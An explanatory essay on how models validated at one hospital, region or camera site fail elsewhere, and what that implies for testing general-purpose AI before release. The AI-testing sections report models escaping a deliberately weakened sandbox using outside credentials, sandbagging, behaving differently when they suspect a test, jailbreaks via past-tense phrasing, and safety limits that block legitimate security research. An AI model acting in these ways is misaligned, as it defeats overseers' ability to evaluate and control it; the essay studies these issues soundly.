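# What multi-site validation failures imply for testing general-purpose AI before release

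## Multi-site validation and pre-deployment evaluation

Multi-site validation is the practice of testing a predictive model in several places, including some that supplied none of the data used to build it. It is most familiar in medicine, where researchers want to know whether a model from one hospital will work in another. Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, before its developer releases it. In both, evaluators observe a model under one set of conditions and infer how it will behave under another. In medicine, satellite mapping and wildlife monitoring, that inference has often been wrong, because models scored well where they were developed and worse elsewhere. Developers of general-purpose AI now base release decisions partly on test results, so they may be able to learn from these earlier failures.

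### A model moves to a second hospital

In an invented example, a university hospital builds a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. The hospital is a site, meaning a place or institution with its own population, equipment and practice. In other fields, a site may be a region or a camera location. The developers train the model on 8,000 of their 10,000 X-rays and test it on the other 2,000, where it flags 90% of the patients who have pneumonia and clears 90% of those who do not.

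Internal validation tests a model on held-back data from the same site that supplied its training data, so it produces an in-distribution score. A model that had merely memorised its training images would fail this test. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes internal validation as a check on reproducibility and overfitting. But *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) repeats a definition under which a validated model must work satisfactorily for patients other than those who supplied its data. The patients who matter may be in another town, where internal validation has not tested the model.

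A regional hospital now wants to use the model. External validation would mean testing the model, without further training, on data from sites that had no part in building it. Van Calster and colleagues call this geographic validation. They also count temporal validation, which uses new patients from the same hospital at a later date. They expect results to differ because patients and measurements vary between hospitals, and both change over time. Any such difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later used on is a distribution shift.

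Case mix is the make-up of the cases at a site, such as how many are severe and how many have the condition at all. Suppose 30% of the X-rayed patients at the university hospital have pneumonia, against 5% at the regional one. Of 1,000 patients at the university hospital, the model flags 270 of the 300 who have pneumonia and 70 of the 700 who don't, so 270 of its 340 flags are right, or 79%. Of 1,000 patients at the regional hospital, it flags 45 of the 50 who have pneumonia and 95 of the 950 who don't, so only 45 of its 140 flags are right, or 32%. A doctor who acts on a flag there is wrong about two times in three, even though the model still correctly classifies 90% of patients with pneumonia and 90% of those without it. In practice, the 90% figures would probably change too, since milder pneumonia is harder to see.

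Many clinical models report a risk instead of a yes or no. Such a model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the condition occurs. For example, about 30% of the patients to whom it assigns a 30% risk should turn out to have the condition. Van Calster and colleagues hold that a change of place or time usually harms calibration more than discrimination, which is the ability to give sick patients higher risks than healthy ones.

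Differences in equipment can cause subtler problems. If the university hospital uses a portable scanner for patients too ill to stand, and those patients more often have pneumonia, the model can raise its score by recognising the scanner. This is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer at the development sites but not elsewhere. The held-back X-rays contain the same pattern, so the shortcut also raises the internal score. It stops working at a hospital that uses one scanner for everybody. Holding back 200,000 X-rays instead of 2,000 would give the developers a more precise estimate for the university hospital but no information about the regional one.

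Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, connect this medical vocabulary with that of machine learning. Internal validation measures in-distribution generalization, and external validation is an attempt to measure out-of-distribution generalization. They adopt the term "validation gap" for the difference between a validation study's setting and the model's intended setting. Under their framework, researchers write down how the two settings differ in patient population, clinical context and technical requirements before choosing how to split their data.

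Medicine does not do this reliably either. Alpers and Westphal read 90 publications from 2021 that appeared to report an external validation. Only 55.6% specified what kind of transfer the study was meant to test, another 25.6% were vague about it, and the rest only discussed external validation as future work. A good result at the regional hospital also doesn't guarantee one at a third hospital. Van Calster and colleagues call a single external validation a snapshot, and they think even tens of good results across varied settings would not guarantee the next one. Medicine therefore offers a clear statement of the problem and a set of methods, more than a record of applying them well.

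### Testing a general-purpose model before release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with guidance from over 100 experts, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can do a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one function or domain. The same model may draft contracts and debug software. For such a model, the equivalent of a site is a deployment context, which covers who uses the model, for what, in which language, through which product and tools, and when. The boundaries of these contexts are hard to draw.

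Developers do most of the testing, with some help from outside testers. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (part of the British government), the research organisation METR, and Frontier Design all tested the model underlying Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release.

The cheapest way to test a model is with a capability benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored in a standard way. For example, Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark contains 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published, and Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them. A benchmark makes it easy to compare one model with the next, at least within one company.

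In red-teaming, people or automated systems search for ways to make a model misbehave. Unlike a fixed benchmark, they can adapt to the model they are testing, but the results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds they get and which tools the model has. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean that the risk is low.

Human studies test how people perform with a model's help. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes one from Anthropic's account of its biological and chemical tests, in which participants worked on demanding scientific scenarios with Mythos 5.2. Thirteen of 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 14 of 16 in a scenario about rare earths said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would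 have taken 15 working days. These are judgements about what would have happened without the model, not measurements of teams who worked without it. The graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Developers then compare such results with risk thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that trigger extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

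OpenAI uses the levels High and Critical, and it determined that both GPT-6.2 models met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. One internal test used flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine that became public between June and August 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra managed to run arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by tightening the default limits on riskier requests, and it conceded that this blocks some legitimate security research.

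It is less clear how a test score determines whether a model has reached a capability threshold. thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher score would have changed it. The complaint seems fair. A threshold defined by what a model would let people do in the world needs an argument connecting it to test scores, and readers see less of that argument than of any other part of the evaluation.

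Developers publish the results in a system card, a document released with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), health questions, hallucinations and deceptive behaviour, along with outside evaluations by the UK institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate evaluations for High and for Critical biological capability. Comparing cards across companies is difficult. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that developers often test different things and, even on the same benchmark, may use different versions, tools or settings.

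### From the test to the world

Using these tests to decide on release requires inferring that the model will behave in use much as it did in testing. One of Anthropic's experiments shows how much depends on that inference. Help Net Security describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computing environment, most of which the model could solve only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1.

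The drop is large and probably meaningful. The 3.1% describes results on scenarios that Anthropic assembled, just as the 90% described the patients of one hospital, so it doesn't predict how often Mythos 5.2 will break out of its environment when customers use it. That rate could be lower, because ordinary tasks seldom require an escape, or higher, because real environments contain inducements to escape that nobody thought to build into the scenarios.

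The system tested also sometimes differs slightly from the one people will use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports agent tests in which the model worked "without the additional safeguards we apply in production". This is a sensible way to examine the model itself, but anyone using the results to predict behavior in deployment has to account for differences in the product as well as in the tasks.

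Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. They attribute this gap to three main limitations of current testing.

Many benchmarks do not measure the capability they are meant to. In a multiple-choice test, a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut, much as the pneumonia model could by recognising the scanner. In experiments, models have also underperformed in evaluations compared with other contexts, which researchers call sandbagging.

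A benchmark score alone is also a poor guide to behaviour in real use, even if the benchmark measures its target well. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. The models' benchmark scores nevertheless stayed close to those of more reliable models.

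Finally, testers cannot foresee every way a model will fail, because they cannot foresee every use. Researchers got past safety training simply by putting harmful requests into the past tense. Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may miss behaviour that emerges only as a conversation develops, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

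Multi-site validation is most relevant to the weak link between test scores and real use. It helps less with benchmarks that measure the wrong thing, since a pneumonia test at least has a definite target, and least with uses that nobody has imagined. General-purpose models also pose a difficulty that X-ray models don't, because they may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real deployment. Their evidence dates from before December 2025, earlier than any of the models named above, but newer documents report similar behaviour. Suspicion of being under evaluation appeared more often in the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in those of any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says this makes the two models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

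### Borrowing from older fields

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws on transport, aerospace and drug development, which have a longer history of testing. Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content, and include the general-purpose models discussed here. The paper's authors, who work at universities and at companies including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, make three proposals.

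One proposal, modelled on medicine regulation, is to use metrics that track real-world performance and to test AI systems both before and after release. Drugs go through staged trials, and afterwards doctors, patients and manufacturers report side effects to a public database. One such database helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and an adjusted dosage for males aged 12 to 17. AI evaluation fell well short of this standard. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the system.

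They also want testers to keep revising what they measure. Car safety work focused first on drivers' errors, then on the crashworthiness of the car, and in Europe it came to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. AI testing might change in a similar way if monitoring showed that a model writes working code that its users misunderstand. Testers would then check whether people can understand the code, as well as whether it runs.

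The remaining proposal is to invest in institutions, shared tools and standards, modelled on the American regulators of food, drugs and road vehicles. Part of the case is the cost of evaluation. Running HELM, a broad benchmark suite from Stanford, once on the 30 models it covered in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones.

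This diagnosis is persuasive and fits the evaluation gap well, but the paper offers less evidence that the borrowed methods will work. It argues from historical cases in which testing regimes succeeded, and it contains no experiment in which the same approach improved predictions about an AI model. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge the obstacles. Developers design generative systems to be open-ended, the same input can produce different outputs, and people may form relationships with a system that change over months. Because nobody can assess every use, the researchers suggest starting with high-risk settings such as medicine, law, education and finance, or with the most vulnerable groups.

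Multi-site validation is narrower and more precise than a whole regulatory regime, and it comes with definitions, study designs and a long record of failures that can be used to test the analogy with general-purpose AI. But the pneumonia model had one task, a right answer for every image, and a second hospital that its developers could name and visit. A general-purpose model has none of these, so it is an open question which lessons carry over.

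## How good scores failed at new hospitals, regions and camera locations

The scanner shortcut in the invented pneumonia example has a real counterpart. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 112,120 images from the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. They did not train the pneumonia models on the Indiana images.

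The results below are AUCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
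|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital model did worse at the other large hospital than at its own. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

The model trained on both hospitals (bottom row) had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two together, but on either hospital alone it did no better than a model trained there. This happened because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of images had that label, than at NIH, where 1.2% did. Most of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUC therefore consisted of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and a model can rank such a pair correctly just by telling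 the hospitals apart. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-ray, gave an AUC of 0.861.

### Recognising the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of Indiana images. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image to mark left and right, and the tokens differed between hospitals. But the network could recognize an NIH image without the token, from most regions of the image on their own.

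A network's ability to recognise the hospital does not prove that a pneumonia model relies on it. To test this, the researchers drew 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases, while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When both hospitals had equal rates, the model scored 0.739 on the pooled test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled set and 0.641 in Indiana. Making the hospital a better predictor of pneumonia raised the internal score and lowered the external one, as we would expect if the model was using the hospital as a shortcut.

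A model with a larger drop may still be the best one to install. Of the three models in the table, the one trained on both hospitals had the largest drop, from 0.931 to 0.815, but also the highest AUC in Indiana. The uncertainty there is wide (0.745 to 0.885), so its lead may be luck. Still, an inflated internal score can make a drop look alarming even when the external result is as good as any other model's.

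A model built for a single hospital can have the same problem. Another network identified with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai was taken on the wards or in the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed how the images differed only when they looked through them by hand.

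More recent studies have found similar drops where differences in equipment explain less. Ishikawa (2026), in *External Benchmarking of Lung Ultrasound Models for Pneumothorax-Related Signs*, tested a model that judges whether the lung slides normally against the chest wall, which helps doctors look for a collapsed lung. Its AUC was 0.9625 on 48 videos from one site and 0.7050 on 213 clips from public online videos. Counting only clips from the same type of probe raised it only to 0.7212. Some of the drop may come from the labels, since Ishikawa took them from titles, narration and captions without having a doctor reread the clips.

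Scores can drop even without a new hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model for recognising COVID-19 on chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 on the dataset that supplied its training images and 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution. The two collection periods overlapped, but the second ran almost a year longer.

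### What counts as sepsis

Labelling may explain part of the difference in pneumonia rates between Mount Sinai and NIH. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as positive if the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other hospitals used. When a model is tested at a new hospital, the definition of a positive case can therefore change as well as the patients.

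The best-known failure of a commercial clinical model involves a sepsis predictor that Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released in 2018. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of hospitals installed the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, about 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). At the alert threshold used in the Michigan study, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

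Epic and the Michigan researchers measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by flagging infections that doctors already suspect.

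*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much a definition can change a score. The study ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system, without showing clinicians the predictions, and scored the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition that American hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under the usual research definition and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance.

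A spread of 0.09 is large compared with the gap of 0.13 to 0.20 between Epic's range and the Michigan result. The comparison is loose because the model versions and definitions differ, but the definition could plausibly explain a good part of the original discrepancy. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since the results Patel and colleagues list from a single study of the first version at nine hospitals still ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Their pooled estimate over all 11 available results was 0.65.

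The second version of Epic's sepsis model performs better than the first. Andrew Wong, who led the Michigan study, also led the new version's first large external test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 encounters in four American health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Epic's own figures for the new model, 0.83 to 0.86, fall within that external range, so the company's claims held up in these health systems, as they had not for the first version.

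Even so, hospitals needed different cut-offs. The model gives a score from 0 to 100, and the cut-off needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's cut-off. At the locally chosen cut-offs, 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis.

The AUCs also exclude some patients. Epic advises against using the model's scores in the first hour if no blood count is available, and following this advice removed 30.1% of sepsis cases from the analysis at Michigan. All four health systems had also tuned the model on their own past patients before switching it on. The study therefore shows the model's performance after local tuning, and its results can't separate the benefit of the new algorithm from that of the tuning.

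### The same measurements in another record system

A model that predicts blood pressure should have fewer of these problems, because nobody disputes what blood pressure is. In *When Validation Fails*, Azam and Singh (2025) trained one on 7,167 intensive-care stays in the MIMIC-III database and tested it on 1,060 patients from another database, eICU. Its inputs included heart rate, temperature and laboratory results.

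Their main measure was R², the share of the variation in blood pressure that the model explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction. An R² of 0 means the model does no better than assigning every patient the average blood pressure of the test group, and a negative value means it does worse. For systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading), R² fell from an already low 0.248 in MIMIC-III to −0.024 in eICU, slightly worse than using the average.

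One possible cause was missing data. eICU had only 16 of the model's 22 inputs, and the researchers filled in the others with typical values from MIMIC-III. They therefore trained another model on the 16 inputs that both databases recorded. Its R² still fell from 0.214 to −0.115, so removing the filled-in values did not prevent the drop.

Azam and Singh infer that inputs with the same name carried different information in the two systems. This could easily happen if one hospital records heart rate automatically every few minutes and another has nurses check it when a patient looks unwell. The second hospital's average would then be skewed towards times when patients were unwell. Measurement frequency differed more between the databases than any other input. But the study did not isolate this cause, because the hospitals, patients and recording practices all changed at once and no experiment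 varied only one of them.

The 16-input model had the worse R² in eICU but the smaller typical error, 17.32 mmHg compared with 18.69. This is impossible on one fixed group of patients, because the model with smaller squared errors must have the higher R². Either the two results come from different groups of patients or one of the figures is wrong. Both models plainly failed in eICU, but these results don't reliably show that the shared inputs did worse.

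The same caution applies to the attempted repairs. Adjusting the predictions with a straight-line correction raised R² to 0.024, and giving more weight to training patients who resembled those in eICU left it at −0.141. The reweighting should have helped more if the only problem had been a different mix of patients.

### Land use, poverty and wild animals

Outside medicine, the standard collection of such cases is *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), which contains ten datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. One task is to classify land or building use in satellite images into 62 categories, such as airports and hospitals. Models trained on images from before 2013 were right about 60% of the time on held-back images from the same years, and 53% of the time on images from 2016 onwards. In Africa, accuracy on the later images was 32%.

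The African result would have been hard to foresee from the internal test, even for someone who carefully checked each region. On held-back images from the training years, accuracy in the worst region was about 58%. The damage came from the combination of geography and time.

Another WILDS task is to estimate household wealth from satellite images of 23 African countries. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth was 0.82 in countries that had supplied training data and 0.78 in countries that had not. Towns are generally richer than the countryside, so a model gets much of that correlation from telling urban areas from rural ones, whereas an aid agency looking for the poorest villages needs it to distinguish one village from another. Koh and colleagues therefore also measured the correlation within urban and rural areas separately and reported the lower of the two, which fell from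 0.57 in countries with training data to 0.45 in those without. The pooled correlation overstates the model's performance for the same reason as the pooled AUC did for pneumonia.

In wildlife monitoring, the background can be the shortcut. A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes a picture when something moves, so thousands of its images share the same trees and rocks. If most of the coyotes in the training data walked past one camera, a network can learn to associate that camera's background with coyotes.

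*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) trained and tested an animal classifier on images from 20 camera locations in the American Southwest. The classifier got 19% of images wrong at the locations where it had trained and 41% wrong at new ones. Cropping each image to the animal, which removes most of the background, lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%. The error rate still more than doubled at new locations, so the background cannot be the whole explanation. Lighting, camera angle and distance also vary between locations, and cropping doesn't remove those differences.

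WILDS includes a larger version of the task, with 323 cameras and 182 categories, nearly all of them species. Overall accuracy fell only from 76% to 72% at new cameras. Koh and colleagues preferred macro F1, which accounts for both missed animals and false identifications and gives every species equal weight. It fell from 47 to 31 out of 100. Common animals and empty frames keep overall accuracy high, so it is a poor measure of how well a model identifies rare species.

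These results come from the standard training methods of their time. Models pretrained on far larger image collections have since scored higher on several WILDS tasks, though a higher score at new sites doesn't by itself mean a smaller gap between scores at familiar and new sites.

### Forest plots that are too close together

*Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton et al., 2020) reports a different fault. The model stayed in its original region, but the test there was too easy.

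Ploton and colleagues used an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa to train a model that estimates forest biomass, the mass of living trees, from satellite and environmental data. When they tested it on plots held back at random, the model explained 53% of the variation in biomass. Neighbouring plots tend to have similar soil, rainfall and history, and a randomly chosen test plot usually has a neighbour in the training data. A model can therefore do well by using its inputs to place a plot roughly and predicting the biomass measured nearby. When the researchers kept the training plots far enough from the test plots, the model explained almost nothing.

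Both tests used the same data and the same type of model. Only the distance between training and test plots changed, which makes the explanation unusually secure. A big dataset and a proper held-out test therefore offer no protection if whoever splits the data treats nearby plots as independent.

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021), Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues objected to the remedy. People who use a biomass map mostly want predictions for places between surveyed plots, some of them close to a plot. A test that forces every prediction to be made far from any data can therefore be too pessimistic, just as random splitting can be too generous. They recommend checking the map at locations sampled randomly from the whole area. The disagreement is about which predictions the map is for. The near-zero result is relevant to a forest with no surveys,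 but not to the gaps in a well-surveyed one.

### When a drop is not the model's fault

Some measures fall at a new site even if the model works exactly as before. The share of correct flags did so in the invented pneumonia example, because the second hospital had a lower prevalence, the proportion of people tested who have the condition. The general formula for the share of positive results that are right is:

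share right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. If both are 90% and prevalence is 20%, about 69% of positive results are right (0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08)). If prevalence is 2%, about 16% are right (0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098)).

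AUC does not depend on prevalence in this way, but it does depend on how hard the patients are to tell apart. In Dutta and colleagues' data, Epic's second sepsis model had an AUC of 0.89 over all visits under the research definition, but 0.75 among people admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Most of them were evidently not septic, so they were easy to rank below the septic patients.

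So two careful studies of one model could report 0.89 and 0.75 at the same hospitals, depending on whether they counted people who went home. This may also help explain why Epic's first version did better at some sites in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, which included emergency visits, than in older studies of admitted patients.

*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate the patients' contribution from the model's. The method depends on where the model will be used. If it is meant for the hospitals that developed it, and data from an outside hospital serve only as a check, the outside patients should be weighted by how well they represent patients at the development hospitals. For example, if the development hospitals treat many people in their eighties and the outside hospital treats few, each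 of those few gets extra weight.

To compare patients on many characteristics at once, the researchers use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's record and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on the development patients, it reconstructs similar patients well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the error shows how unusual a patient is. If the model performs as well on the reweighted patients as it did internally, the original gap probably came from case mix. Any gap that remains after reweighting points to a different problem.

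Researchers used data on 10,693 patients from five Dutch hospitals to predict who would die within 30 days of a heart-valve procedure. Each hospital in turn served as the external test site, while the other four supplied the development data. Four of the five hospitals showed a gap between internal and external performance. Matching reduced or removed the gap at three of them but not at the fourth, Hospital 5.

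Hospital 5 also shows the limits of matching. Its death rate was 2.7%, compared with 3.4% at the others, and matching raised it only to 2.8%. Patients with similar records were less likely to die there, perhaps because of better care or something the records did not capture. Matching on patients' characteristics can't correct for that. If the outside hospital treats no patients from some group, such as people over 85, matching also can't show how the model performs on them.

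When doctors will use the model at the outside hospital, reweighting would not show how well it will work there, because it would give too little weight to some of the patients they will treat. In that case, Azizmalayeri and colleagues leave the patient mix unchanged and report results separately for familiar and unfamiliar patients. Predictions were markedly worse for the unfamiliar group at all five hospitals. At two hospitals that group was small, and the researchers think doctors could use the model there if it flagged such patients and withheld its predictions for them. A drop in performance caused by case mix may not mean the model is defective, but the patients still get bad predictions.

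### What the failures share

In nearly all of these cases, the internal test data contained the same pattern that the model had exploited in training. The hospital's tokens, the billing codes and the neighbouring forest plots appeared in both the training and test data. Pooled scores also repeatedly made the problem hard to see, because models could score well by telling hospitals apart, or towns from villages, when users needed them to make distinctions within each group.

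The cases differ in what would have prevented the failure. Splitting the existing data differently exposed the biomass model's weakness without a visit to another forest. The hospitals using Epic's model needed their own cut-offs and an agreed definition of sepsis. For the satellite model in Africa, there seems to be no substitute for recent African images. The cases also don't give a typical loss that could be applied to other fields, because a fall of 0.1 in AUC is not comparable to a fall of 0.1 in R² or in a correlation.

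These failures also differ in how well researchers understand their causes. Zech and colleagues changed the pneumonia rates, Dutta and colleagues changed the definition, and Ploton and colleagues changed the distance between plots, each while holding the rest nearly constant. In the blood-pressure study and most of the WILDS comparisons, many things changed at once. Those results show that a model failed in a new place, which is enough reason not to use it there, but they are much less useful for predicting where it will fail next.

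## Whether broad training removes the problem

Broad training is probably the strongest objection to using multi-site failures as a guide to general-purpose AI. Most of the models that failed at new sites were trained on data from few sites. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia models, for example, were trained on data from one or two hospitals. Developers train general-purpose models on text and images from an enormous range of places. A shortcut that works at only one hospital does little to reduce a model's training error when the data come from thousands of sources, and a hospital that resembles many in the training data is hardly new to the model.

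The objection combines three claims. As models and their training data grow, average accuracy at new sites might rise, the gap between familiar and new sites might close, or the gap might become predictable, so that a developer could work out accuracy at a new site from an ordinary test score. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, a model that improves from 80% to 90% at familiar sites and from 70% to 80% at new ones has become more accurate at both, but the gap is still ten points. If the gap were always ten points, a developer could easily plan for it.

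### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence for predictability. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. They tested each model on held-back data from its training source and on shifted data, then plotted the two scores against each other.

For many shifts, the points lay almost on a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation across 219 models in a comparison between ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and a second test set that other researchers had assembled in nearly the same way. For the WILDS satellite images, scored by accuracy in the worst region, it explained 98.4% across 162 models. More training data from the same source, longer training or a different design moved a model along the line but not off it.

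The points line up best after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy under shift) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and a and b are constants estimated from the models' scores. Suppose a is 0 and b is 0.7. A model with 90% in-distribution accuracy would score 81.5% under shift, and a model with 99% would score 94.8%, so the gap falls from 8.5 points to 4.2. But shift nearly doubles the weaker model's error rate and multiplies the stronger model's by about five. The gap therefore narrows when measured as a difference in accuracy but widens when measured as a ratio of error rates. If errors are harmful, the ratio seems more relevant.

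Miller and colleagues also use a simple mathematical model to explain why such lines appear. They represent two classes, such as cats and dogs, as two clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α, nudges them in a random direction and multiplies their spread by γ. With so many dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to the boundary that a particular classifier draws between the classes, so the nudge hardly affects accuracy. Linear classifiers therefore all fall near a line with slope α/γ. The argument requires the shift to be independent of the model, so it fails if somebody chooses the shift after studying the model, as people do when they search for jailbreaks.

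The linear correlation between accuracy at familiar and new sites also disappeared in the one comparison between hospitals. That comparison used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, and the task was to identify whether an image contained tumour. Models that were right about 95% of the time at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this spread, and pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation.

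Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even make the correlation negative, so that models with better internal scores do worse elsewhere. No existing theory lets developers reliably predict which kind of shift they will face.

### Models above the line

Effective robustness is a model's accuracy under shift minus the value the line predicts from its in-distribution accuracy. In the example above, a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy and 86% under shift would have an effective robustness of 4.5 points. A broadly trained model that consistently scored above the line would support the claim that broad training narrows the gap.

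*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes how OpenAI compared CLIP, its model trained to match images with their captions, with a conventional image network trained only on ImageNet. OpenAI stopped training the conventional network when it matched CLIP's ImageNet accuracy. As the test images became less like ImageNet, the conventional network got much worse, while CLIP stayed fairly accurate. The models' equal ImageNet scores did not show this benefit of broad training.

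Later work traced the advantage to the variety of CLIP's training data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) rules out the number of images as the cause, because a larger random sample from the same source raises accuracy without raising effective robustness.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports a more direct test. The researchers trained CLIP models on different parts of a web image collection, one restricted to natural photographs and another to renditions such as drawings. When they tested the models on sketches and other renditions, the effective robustness of the model trained on photographs was much closer to that of an ordinary ImageNet model. CLIP apparently handles sketches well largely because it was trained on them. Broad training therefore helps most in contexts that the training data cover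 and gives much less assurance about the rest. Outsiders can't easily tell which contexts CLIP's training data cover, since OpenAI has not released the data.

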